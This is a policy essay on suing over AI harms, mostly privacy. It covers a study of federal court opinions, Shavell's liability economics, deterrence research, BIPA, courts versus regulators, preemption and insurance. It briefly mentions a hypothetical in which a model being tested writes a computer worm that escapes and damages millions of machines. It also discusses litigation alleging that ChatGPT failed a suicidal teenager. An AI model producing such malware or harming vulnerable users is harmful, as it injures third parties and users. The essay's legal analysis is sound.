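No single court list covers American privacy suits. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026), a study by four University of Washington researchers, is the nearest thing for AI. They searched the federal government's online archive of court opinions, which are judges' written explanations of their rulings, and found 727 that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. One of the researchers read them all and discarded 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute.

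The researchers then developed seven categories by reading samples of ten opinions at a time, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest. Two of the researchers classified a random 50 opinions by hand, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

| Topic | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in legal proceedings, such as filings written by a chatbot | 217 |
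| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, mostly torts | 38 |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

Data protection makes up 7.7% of the 559 opinions and harmful conduct 6.8%. The largest group concerns lawyers and litigants who misuse AI in court. Excluding that group leaves 342 opinions, of which data protection makes up 12.6% and harmful conduct 11.1%. The two categories together account for 81 opinions in twenty years, although the number of AI opinions of all kinds has more than doubled since 2023.

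Some of the 81 bear little resemblance to a claim by a person injured by AI. In the harmful conduct group, a passenger claimed that Uber's software had rated her ride as a high risk for sexual assault and that Uber did nothing about it, and a company complained that another firm had used its AI service without paying.

Yu and colleagues compared the 342 opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. About 15% of the incidents involved discrimination or software that worked worse for some groups, against 6.4% of the opinions. Another 26% of the incidents involved safety failures and technical limitations, for which the researchers found no clear legal counterpart. They conclude that litigation depends less on where AI does harm than on which harms the law already recognises.

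The privacy figures support this, though the researchers do not mention it. Privacy and security account for 7.7% of incidents, so data protection is over-represented in court. The likely reason is BIPA, which the researchers call the most notable source of these disputes. Claimants alleging discrimination often have to prove that the defendant intended to discriminate, which is very hard when software made the choice.

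The comparison is rough. A single coder matched the two sets of categories, and the database covers only the harms that people notice and report. The search would have missed an opinion that refers to an "algorithm" but never to artificial intelligence. Most suits end without a written opinion, and the study excludes state courts, where the Raines are suing and many BIPA cases are heard.

The next table puts the three countries side by side. Its rows count different things, so nobody should divide one by another.

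| Place | Count | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| England | 33 privacy and data protection claims in the High Court's List in 2024 | County court claims, phone hacking, settlements before a claim |
| New Zealand | Nine leading judgments on the torts from 2000 to 2021 | Minor rulings, settlements, Tribunal cases, complaints to the Commissioner |
| United States, federal courts | 81 opinions on AI and data protection or harmful conduct, 2006 to April 2026 | State courts, cases without an opinion |
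| Illinois | 427 BIPA suits in 2024 | Claims under other laws, claims that employers settled privately |

Even so, differences in counting can't easily explain the gap between Illinois and England. Illinois has about a fifth of the population of England and Wales, but plaintiffs filed 427 suits under one Illinois statute in the year that the English List recorded 33 claims. Many of the Illinois suits also covered hundreds or thousands of people.

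### When should a company fear a lawsuit?

A low number of claims could mean that companies ignore the risk of being sued, or that they fear lawsuits enough to stop harming people. To judge which is likelier, it helps to know when a company that cares only about money would take precautions.

The standard answer comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a company spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best if the company chooses the *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

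*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

This is the cost of care plus the expected harm. At the best level, the last pound spent on care prevents exactly one pound of expected harm. If victims always sued and the company always paid in full, it would face the same sum and choose the same level of care. But victims sue only with probability *q*, and the company cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. So it minimises something smaller:

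*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If a company could do 100 million of harm, owns 40 million, and expects to be sued one time in four, it will take only as much care as if the harm were 10 million.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984) uses this reasoning to compare lawsuits with regulation. He names four factors, three of which can make lawsuits the worse tool.

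One problem is that nobody may sue. Shavell's examples are health and environmental risks, where victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or the harm is spread so widely that no victim loses enough to sue. Both obstacles are common with AI, such as when smart glasses identify a stranger or a shop scans its customers.

Another problem is that some defendants cannot pay. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examined people and firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this to companies that sell legal advice from AI. Many of these companies are young and have little money, and their customers, who use them because they cannot afford a lawyer, would need one to sue. Clearview, which offered the plaintiffs in its class action shares instead of cash, is a larger example.

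Shavell's third factor is knowledge. Lawsuits leave companies to weigh risks themselves, which works badly if the regulator understands those risks better. With AI this factor usually favours lawsuits, since the developer has the logs and test results and the regulator does not. The remaining factor, administrative cost, also tends to favour lawsuits, because courts only have to act after harm occurs, while inspectors have to check everyone. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, which replaces most lawsuits over them, delivers 85% of damages to victims.

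Shavell's model usually favours combining regulation with lawsuits. A regulator who cannot tell dangerous companies from safe ones has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safe ones and too lax for the dangerous ones. If the dangerous ones also fear being sued, the regulator can set a lower standard and rely on lawsuits to make them do more. Where hardly anyone sues, or hardly any company can pay damages, lawsuits add nothing to regulation.

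An exemption removes the regulator's standard, so any financial incentive to take care has to come from *q* × min(*h*, *y*). Exempting research can be sensible, because risks vary too much between projects for a uniform rule to fit well, and because a university can be found and can pay. An exemption for covert filming by private individuals is much harder to defend, because victims rarely find out and the person wearing the camera may own very little.

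The kind of liability also affects how much of an activity companies do. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so liability gives it no reason to do less. A shop that secures its face data perfectly could scan ten times as many people at no extra legal risk. Under BIPA, each additional person scanned without consent increases the damages the company could owe, so it has a reason to scan fewer people.

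### A million people who each lose 10

Suppose a company misuses the data of a million people and each loses 10 in local currency, for a total harm of 10 million. The company could have prevented this by spending 2 million, which would have been worthwhile for society. But it has a financial reason to do so only if it expects to pay more than 2 million for the harm.

The answer depends on how people can sue. Suppose that any case they bring has a 30% chance of success. If people have to sue individually, almost nobody will, because an English court charges about £35 to start even the smallest claim. Suppose one person in 10,000 is angry enough to do it. If people can sue as a group but have to sign up, suppose one in ten does, which is about the share of Morrisons workers who joined their claim. A class action covers everybody. If a statute sets damages at 1,000 per person, suppose one person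 in 1,000 would sue alone for that sum.

| Kind of suit | People covered | Expected liability, rich company | Expected liability, start-up with assets of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual suits | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Group that people must join | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Class action | 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| Individual suits, fixed damages | 1,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
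| Class action, fixed damages | 1,000,000 | 300 million | 1.5 million |

If people sue individually, the company expects to pay 300 for 10 million of harm, so it will not spend 2 million to prevent the harm. A group action that people must join does not change that decision, and probably no solicitor would take the case, since signing up each member would cost more than 10. An ordinary class action is the first arrangement under which the rich company saves money by preventing the harm. It is also profitable for the lawyers, who could earn 2.5 million, a quarter of the damages.

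With fixed damages and a class action, the expected bill is thirty times the harm. A company would spend far more than $10 million to prevent $10 million of harm, or stop offering the product, as Ring and Google did with face recognition in Illinois. In practice, judges and settlements reduce the bill. At about $94 per person, as in the Facebook settlement, the expected bill would be $28 million, still almost three times the harm.

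A legislature could set the fixed sum by dividing each person's loss by the chance that the company pays. For the class action, this gives 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33 per person. For individual suits, it gives more than 330,000 per person, which no legislature would enact. Whether people can sue together therefore matters more than the size of the fixed sum.

The start-up never expects to pay more than 1.5 million, whatever damages the statute sets, so it does not spend the 2 million. Larger damages cannot fix this, but compulsory insurance might, if the insurer checks how the company behaves and prices the policy accordingly.

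After *Lloyd* and *Prismall*, an English claimant with a small privacy loss is in the first row. An American claimant is in the third row if the case survives the rules on standing and arbitration, and in the last row if a statute like BIPA applies. New Zealand may be closer to the United States than it looks, because its Supreme Court allowed a claim on behalf of everyone who does not opt out in *Southern Response v Ross* (2020), a case about earthquake insurance. The judges still require a common interest, and nobody appears to have brought a privacy tort claim this way.

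The table leaves out the company's legal costs and bad publicity, which can be larger than the damages. It also assumes that courts judge correctly. If they sometimes punish careful companies, companies cannot avoid the risk of lawsuits by behaving well. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) shows that this risk can discourage useful activity, and suggests that complying with a safety standard should sometimes reduce or remove a company's liability.

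### What studies of liability have found

Most evidence on whether liability changes behaviour comes from medicine, because many American states have limited the damages patients can recover from doctors and hospitals. They did this at different times, so researchers can compare them with states that changed nothing.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Using standard measures of avoidable harm in hospital, such as infections and surgical errors, they found that patient safety gradually declined compared with states without new caps. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that complications rose where states capped damages but fell where states stopped making one defendant pay for the mistakes of others, presumably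 because doctors then bore more of the cost of their own mistakes. Several companies usually share responsibility for an AI product, so how a court divides the damages among them could matter as much as the total.

Fear of liability can also produce waste. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) studied elderly Americans treated for heart disease. In states that had reduced doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients was 5% to 9% lower, with no substantial difference in deaths or complications. So the extra treatment in other states had mainly protected doctors from lawsuits.

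Research on drivers is less conclusive. Some American states replaced many lawsuits over car accidents with payments from the victim's own insurer. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared states from 1970 to 1998 and found that this increased traffic deaths, but a RAND study by David Loughran (2001) found no discernible effect on fatal accidents. New Zealand went further in 1974, when it abolished most injury suits. The legal scholar Craig Brown (1985) found no sign that this had made its roads more dangerous. But the government had also cut the speed limit during the oil crisis, which could have hidden an effect.

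The study closest to a deliberate exemption is about small aircraft. In 1994 Congress barred most product liability suits against their makers once a plane is 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes on either side of that age and found that accidents became less likely after the exemption began. They think owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. An exemption may therefore not always make people less safe. But the result depends on victims who can protect themselves, and a passer-by can do very little about a doorbell camera.

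These studies suggest that liability often changes behaviour, though not always in the intended direction. They mostly concern insured professionals whose victims know they were hurt. Privacy cases differ in both respects, and there is little evidence about them.

One line of research tests whether customers punish careless companies, which would make lawsuits less necessary. In 2014 hackers stole the details of 56 million payment cards from the American hardware chain Home Depot. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined debit card sales at 302 of its stores for the 20 weeks around the announcement. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival chain, with 114 that were farther away, reasoning that only the first group's angry customers could easily switch. They found no difference in sales between the two groups.

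The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 10% loss. The store-visit estimates are more precise and make a loss above about 5% unlikely. The design also cannot detect a loss of customers that was equal across all stores. Still, Home Depot warned investors about the costs of litigation and repairs but not about lost customers. It later settled with consumers for about $19.5 million, or roughly 35 cents per stolen card.

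Laws that force companies to announce data breaches may work better than that result implies. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated that identity theft caused by breaches fell by about 6%. Announcements can help people protect themselves or sue, and the study does not separate the two effects.

Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014) examined more than 230 federal data breach suits from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Companies therefore have a reason to help victims quickly, but this doesn't mean they will do more to prevent breaches. Companies that offer monitoring may also behave better in other ways that make suits less likely.

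No published study appears to measure whether privacy suits make companies collect less data or protect it better. The product changes companies made in Illinois and the safeguards that followed the chatbot suits suggest that lawsuits may deter companies, but these are individual cases with several possible causes.

Researchers could get better evidence from events that have already happened. *Rosenbach* suddenly made BIPA a serious legal risk for companies in January 2019, and the legislature greatly reduced that risk in August 2024. A researcher could compare employers in Illinois with similar ones across the border in Indiana to see whether the Illinois employers stopped using fingerprint clocks after the ruling and went back to them after the amendment. In England, data protection claims in the High Court collapsed between 2021 and 2022. If those claims had been making companies careful,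 the breaches that companies must report to the Information Commissioner should have become more frequent or more serious afterwards, relative to countries without a similar fall in claims.

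## What courts do well and badly as governors of AI

Nobody has measured how much privacy suits deter, so the argument over courts is mainly about how they work compared with regulators. Most people who favour lawsuits want courts to fill in until a regulator exists and to supplement it afterwards, and few want courts to govern AI alone.

### The case for courts

In American law, everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, so courts can hold an AI developer liable without any new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a company whose researchers test a model by getting it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners have never dealt with the company, but they can still sue it for negligence.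 Hardly any judge had considered a general-purpose model when the article appeared, but Judge Conway has since used similar reasoning about a chatbot in *Garcia*.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also argue that a judge can look at what a company did, while a regulator has to foresee a danger and write a rule. They add that companies may find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency, though companies can still lobby legislatures to restrict tort claims. Even so, the three would choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one.

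Victims can also act when an agency does not. Texas had a biometric law for two decades before its attorney general used it. By then, Illinois residents had sued Facebook and won a settlement. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that transparency rules, bias audits and ethics codes are inadequate on their own, and that lawmakers should add private rights of action. They cite the law professor Lauren Henry Scholz, who argues that private suits bring in money and information that regulators lack. But they also want better-funded regulators, and they praise the Federal Communications Commission for fining wireless carriers nearly $200 million in April 2024 for sharing customers' locations.

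Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose evidence. In American civil cases each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. The best-known result is the archive of tens of millions of pages of tobacco industry papers, which the companies had to open to the public when they settled with Minnesota in 1998. A state and a health insurer brought that case, but a bereaved family can demand documents in the same way. The public may never see them, because judges often let companies hand them over on condition that the other side keeps them secret.

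Discovery also gives companies a perverse incentive not to keep records that could prove they knew of a danger, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that AI companies will avoid investigating risks. The Raines rely heavily on the messages that OpenAI's moderation software flagged, and a company without such software would have had no flags to hand over.

### The case against

The most basic objection is that a court usually has to wait until someone is hurt. A judge can stop a threatened wrong, but the claimant generally has to show that it is imminent and that she is personally in danger. A regulator can have wider powers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill pending in Congress, would let a cabinet secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals.

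Waiting for harm to occur matters most when the harm could be too large for any company to pay for, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair. They also describe a problem that resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win. Suppose five companies build equally dangerous models and only the fear of lawsuits restrains them. The company that most underestimates the danger will release its model first.

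Judges also see one dispute at a time. If a jury decides that ChatGPT should have ended its conversations with Adam Raine, other companies may start ending conversations with teenagers who mention suicide, including some whom a patient reply would have helped. Those teenagers are not part of the case. An agency could consult psychiatrists and young people before writing a rule, although agencies don't always do so.

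In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball notes that most tort cases are dismissed or settled, so they produce no public finding of fact and no precedent. *Garcia* settled on secret terms after nearly fifteen months in court, so the next family has to start again. Settlement terms are often secret because both sides want it, the company to avoid admitting anything and the family to get money sooner. Ball adds that juries can award very different sums for similar injuries, and that only about half the money in tort litigation reaches victims.

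Judges and jurors may also lack the expertise to decide whether a developer tested its model properly. They can hear expert witnesses, but the leading specialists often have close ties to the companies, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Regulators have similar trouble. Ball thinks that agencies adopt new technology too slowly to supervise AI. He points out that Congress has not properly funded even the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, a policy both political parties support. A judge who hears well-paid experts from both sides may understand a particular model better than an agency with a handful of engineers, but the judge can't monitor the company afterwards.

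Results also depend on the state, because each has its own tort law. American courts have disagreed for years about whether gun makers are liable for shootings, and Van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement about developers whose models help criminals. This variation has some value, since other states could learn from Illinois's experience with BIPA. For victims, though, it mostly means that a claim that would succeed in one state can fail in another.

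Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Law of Private Remedies in the Governance of AI*, attribute much of the difficulty courts have in governing AI to the assumption that private law exists to compensate individuals. One act by an AI system can affect huge numbers of people, and money does not repair every wrong. They want courts to take a social perspective and make more use of remedies other than damages. Some of the most useful results so far support this approach. Detroit's police changed their rules on arrests, and Clearview closed its database to most private customers, because claimants had asked for changes in conduct. Both changes came from settlements, however, so neither case shows that a judge would have ordered them.

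### Should people sue if they have lost nothing?

Goldberg and Hansen oppose new private rights of action over AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a white paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank. They accept that injured people should be able to sue, and think existing law already lets them. They object to statutes that let private lawyers collect penalties when nobody has been harmed. A regulator who finds an honest mistake can give the company time to correct it, but a lawyer who earns a share of the penalty has no reason to wait.

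Goldberg and Hansen's main evidence comes from other statutes. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows damages of up to $1,500 for each unwanted call or text. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. One jury verdict came to about $925 million, and an appeals court sent the award back because it might be unconstitutionally large. A woman who called herself a "tester" sued more than 600 hotels in five years over the disability information on their websites, without intending to stay at them. The federal standing rule should block such claims, but Goldberg and Hansen point out that it does not bind state courts.

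These examples show that fixed penalties attract lawyers, as intended. They don't show how many of the 2,788 cases were baseless, and some of the increase may reflect more illegal calls. Lawyers received 15% of Facebook's settlement, the largest under BIPA, so the claim that they "keep the statutory penalties for themselves" is wrong in that case.

Goldberg and Hansen disagree with Hartzog and colleagues mainly about what counts as an injury. If a shop scans a customer's face without asking and deletes the scan a month later, Goldberg and Hansen would probably say she has lost nothing. The Illinois legislature decided that the scan itself wronged her. People who agree with Illinois will see the suits as enforcement, while others will see them as penalties for a technicality. Requiring proof of loss would stop the abuse of these suits, but it would also end nearly every claim over face scanning.

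### Should judges fill an omission that legislators made on purpose?

The argument so far applies to any use of AI. Exempted uses raise a further question, because legislators considered them and decided not to regulate them. Amazon has argued that legislators made such a decision about doorbell cameras, and the dissenters in *Hosking* made a similar argument about New Zealand's news media.

People who favour deference argue that legislators are elected and can weigh the interests of people who would never appear in a lawsuit. An exemption may also have been needed to win the votes that passed the rest of the statute, so a judge who removes its benefit changes the bargain after one side has kept its part. Doing so is also unfair to people who relied on the exemption, because the court decides what they should have done only after they have acted.

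In England, for example, Parliament created a right to compensation for unfair dismissal and capped the amount. In *Johnson v Unisys* (2001), an employee who had received about £11,700 from a tribunal sued his former employer for some £400,000, saying that the way it dismissed him had made him mentally ill. The House of Lords refused to develop a common-law claim that would have avoided the cap, because Parliament had already provided a remedy for that wrong and limited its amount.

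An exemption from a regulator's rules does not give anyone permission to injure people. Registration, audits and impact assessments cost money for everyone they cover, including the many who would never harm anybody. A tort claim costs careful users little and applies only after someone is hurt. Legislators can therefore sensibly exempt a small firm from these requirements and still expect it to pay for damage it causes. Courts have long held people liable for harm even when no rule required the precaution they failed to take. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. No statute required tugs to carry a radio receiver, and most did not, but an American appeals court still held the owners responsible.

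That reply is strongest for injuries that tort law already covers. Carelessly sinking someone's cargo was already recognised as a wrong in 1932, but there is no similar agreement about inferring a stranger's illness from her shopping. A judge who recognises a new tort for such inferences is deciding which uses of data to allow, which looks much more like the decision the legislature made when it wrote the exemption.

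A more workable view is that the answer depends on why legislators created the exemption. The exemptions and limits below come from earlier cases.

| Reason for the omission | Example | What a judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| To spare ordinary people a company's duties | Personal use under New Zealand's Privacy Act | Hear claims over serious invasions |
| The legislature lacked the power | National security in the EU's AI Act | Draw no conclusion from it |
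| Another law already applies | Banks under BIPA | Ask whether that law gives victims any remedy |
| To protect a valuable activity | Research under the AI Act | Hear claims about careless research, but not treat the research itself as a wrong |
| To leave enforcement to one office | Colorado's AI act | Refuse claims that depend on the act's own duties |
| To end liability | American makers of older small aircraft | Refuse the claim |

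The Colorado example suggests a useful test, which is whether the claim would exist if the legislature had never passed the statute. A rejected applicant who alleges racial discrimination would have a claim without the AI act, so a court can hear it without contradicting the legislature. If she sues for negligence because the employer never sent her the explanation that the act requires, she is enforcing the act herself, which legislators ruled out. New Zealand's Court of Appeal made much the same distinction in *Peters*.

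A weakness of this view is that legislators rarely record a single reason for an exemption. One may vote for a research exemption to protect science and another because a university in her district asked for it. Lawyers on each side will choose the reason that suits them, and a developer can't know in advance which one the judge will accept. A fixed rule, such as Justice Tipping's rule in *Hosking* that only clear words keep the courts out, is easier to apply.

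If judges need a default, they should consider who could get a mistake corrected. Companies that lose a case can ask the legislature to overrule it, as they did in Illinois, where lawmakers cut BIPA damages eighteen months after *Cothron*. People who walk past doorbell cameras have no trade association to lobby for them. The law professor Einer Elhauge made a general version of this argument in 2002, suggesting that judges should sometimes read an unclear statute against the group better able to get it changed. His argument supports hearing the claim when the reason for an exemption is unclear, but it doesn't justify ignoring a clear reason.

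### Preemption and savings clauses

In the United States, Congress can settle the question for every state by preempting state law. A federal statute may do this expressly, or by implication if a state rule makes it impossible to obey federal law or frustrates what Congress was trying to achieve. Many statutes contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws or claims that survive.

Small differences in a federal statute's wording decide whether it blocks tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. Federal law barred states from imposing different "requirements" on approved medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that a tort duty is a requirement, so he could not sue over the design. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat's propeller had killed a woman who fell overboard. The federal statute barred a state "law or regulation"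 on boat safety, but a savings clause preserved common-law liability, and the Court let her husband's case go ahead. It also rejected the argument that the Coast Guard had settled the matter when it studied propeller guards and decided not to require them. A regulator's considered decision not to regulate something therefore does not necessarily stop juries from finding it unsafe.

But a savings clause, which preserves common-law liability, does not always protect a lawsuit. Federal rules in the 1980s let car makers choose between airbags and other devices. Alexis Geier, who was hurt in a car without an airbag, relied on such a clause. The Supreme Court ruled against her five to four in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), because regulators had deliberately wanted a mix of devices and a verdict for her would have required airbags. Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda*, the Court allowed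 a suit over a car maker's choice of seat belt because preserving that choice had not been an important federal aim. American judges therefore already consider why regulators left something out of a rule.

Congress has considered several AI proposals in 2026 that would displace state law:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have displaced California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, but not laws on the use or deployment of models, Roll Call reported.
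- In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act. A policy director at AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The bill is pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. They had published no text, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
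- A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

None of these had become law by early December, so state tort claims against developers continue as before. The June draft might have blocked some of them. The Raines complain partly about deployment, such as the lack of parental alerts, and partly about how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o. If the word "laws" in the draft included tort duties, as "requirements" did in *Riegel*, the deployment claims would probably have survived, but the design and testing claims might not have.

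The Senate proposal raises a different risk, which is that its federal duty of care could replace the state duty that victims can now enforce, leaving them unable to enforce either unless Congress also lets them sue over the federal one. A sentence preserving common-law claims would prevent most of this, though under *Geier* a company could still argue that a particular verdict conflicts with a federal decision.

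The FRONTIER Act contains one explicit shield against lawsuits, which protects licensed auditors of frontier models but not the developers. If a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed comes about, victims can sue the auditors only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss. Someone who suspects that an auditor sold a favourable report would therefore have to make a convincing case before seeing the auditor's files.

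Congress will probably have to start again in 2027, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the differences between states to disappear.

### Designs that combine lawsuits with regulation

Legislators can correct some of the faults of private suits without abolishing them. Fixed damages make small losses worth suing over, but can produce absurd totals. Illinois now allows one recovery per person. The federal Truth in Lending Act instead caps the total in a class action at $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A similar cap would have prevented White Castle's theoretical $17 billion liability. But $1 million would be trivial for Google, so a biometric law would do better to keep the percentage and drop the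 dollar limit.

Fixed damages don't help a claimant who cannot prove what went wrong inside a model. Shifting the burden of proof would help her more. The EU's Product Liability Directive does this when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. A Connecticut bill that passed the state's Senate in 2024, but did not become law that year, would have favored developers instead. According to Hartzog and colleagues, it presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if the developer had documented its system and given its customers the information they needed to assess it. A claimant who could not rebut that presumption would lose.

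Together, the two presumptions could reverse the incentive to avoid looking for risks. A developer that tested its model and kept the results would start with an advantage in court, while one that kept no records would have to prove it had been careful.

Mandatory disclosure has the same aim, doesn't depend on anyone suing first, and helps people find out that they have a claim. Its value depends on who can read what companies disclose. The FRONTIER Act would exempt auditors' reports from freedom of information requests, so an injured person could not get them from the government. She would have to sue before she could ask a court to order the developer to produce them. But Hartzog and colleagues argue that transparency alone does not put anything right. A published risk report helps a victim only if some law lets her act on it.

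Where nobody has lost enough to sue, a public-interest claimant can bring the case. Groups like the ACLU can ask for changes in conduct and don't need to earn a share of damages, but they do need donors and will choose cases that suit their campaigns. In employment law, California's Private Attorneys General Act lets a worker sue for penalties on the state's behalf, with 65% of the penalties going to the state. The worker must first notify a state agency, which can take up the matter itself. This requirement partly answers Goldberg and Hansen, because a public official sees each claim before it reaches court.

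Compulsory insurance can help when the defendant cannot pay, which none of these designs does. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear power in the United States. It requires reactor operators to buy private insurance, makes all of them contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and caps their total liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that AI would be as easy to insure, since nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Some researchers think insurers supervise their customers less than people suppose. Insurers can also leave the market, and a law requiring a policy that nobody sells amounts to a ban. In the 1980s American vaccine makers, day-care centres and town governments struggled to find cover, which Ball blames on unpredictable tort liability.

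Ball's own proposal would give up some lawsuits in return for better precautions. The government would license private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a higher standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, but would still be liable under consumer protection and civil rights law. Several certifiers would compete, so developers could compare their methods and costs. The government would oversee the certifiers to keep them from competing by lowering their standards.

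Shielding certified developers from liability is attractive because someone would check them before anyone is hurt, which courts cannot do. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such shields remove the reason to do more than the certificate requires, at a time when nobody knows what good safety practice will look like in a few years. Certifiers that depend on developers' fees may also compete by being lenient, whatever the government intends.

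When a developer chooses certification, a stranger whom one of its users later injures loses the right to sue the developer, despite having had no say in the bargain. A compensation fund would make the trade fairer. The boundaries of "misuse" would also be hard to draw. OpenAI already argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT by discussing suicide with it, so under a shield like Ball's, a case like his could begin with a dispute over whether a child in distress was misusing the product.
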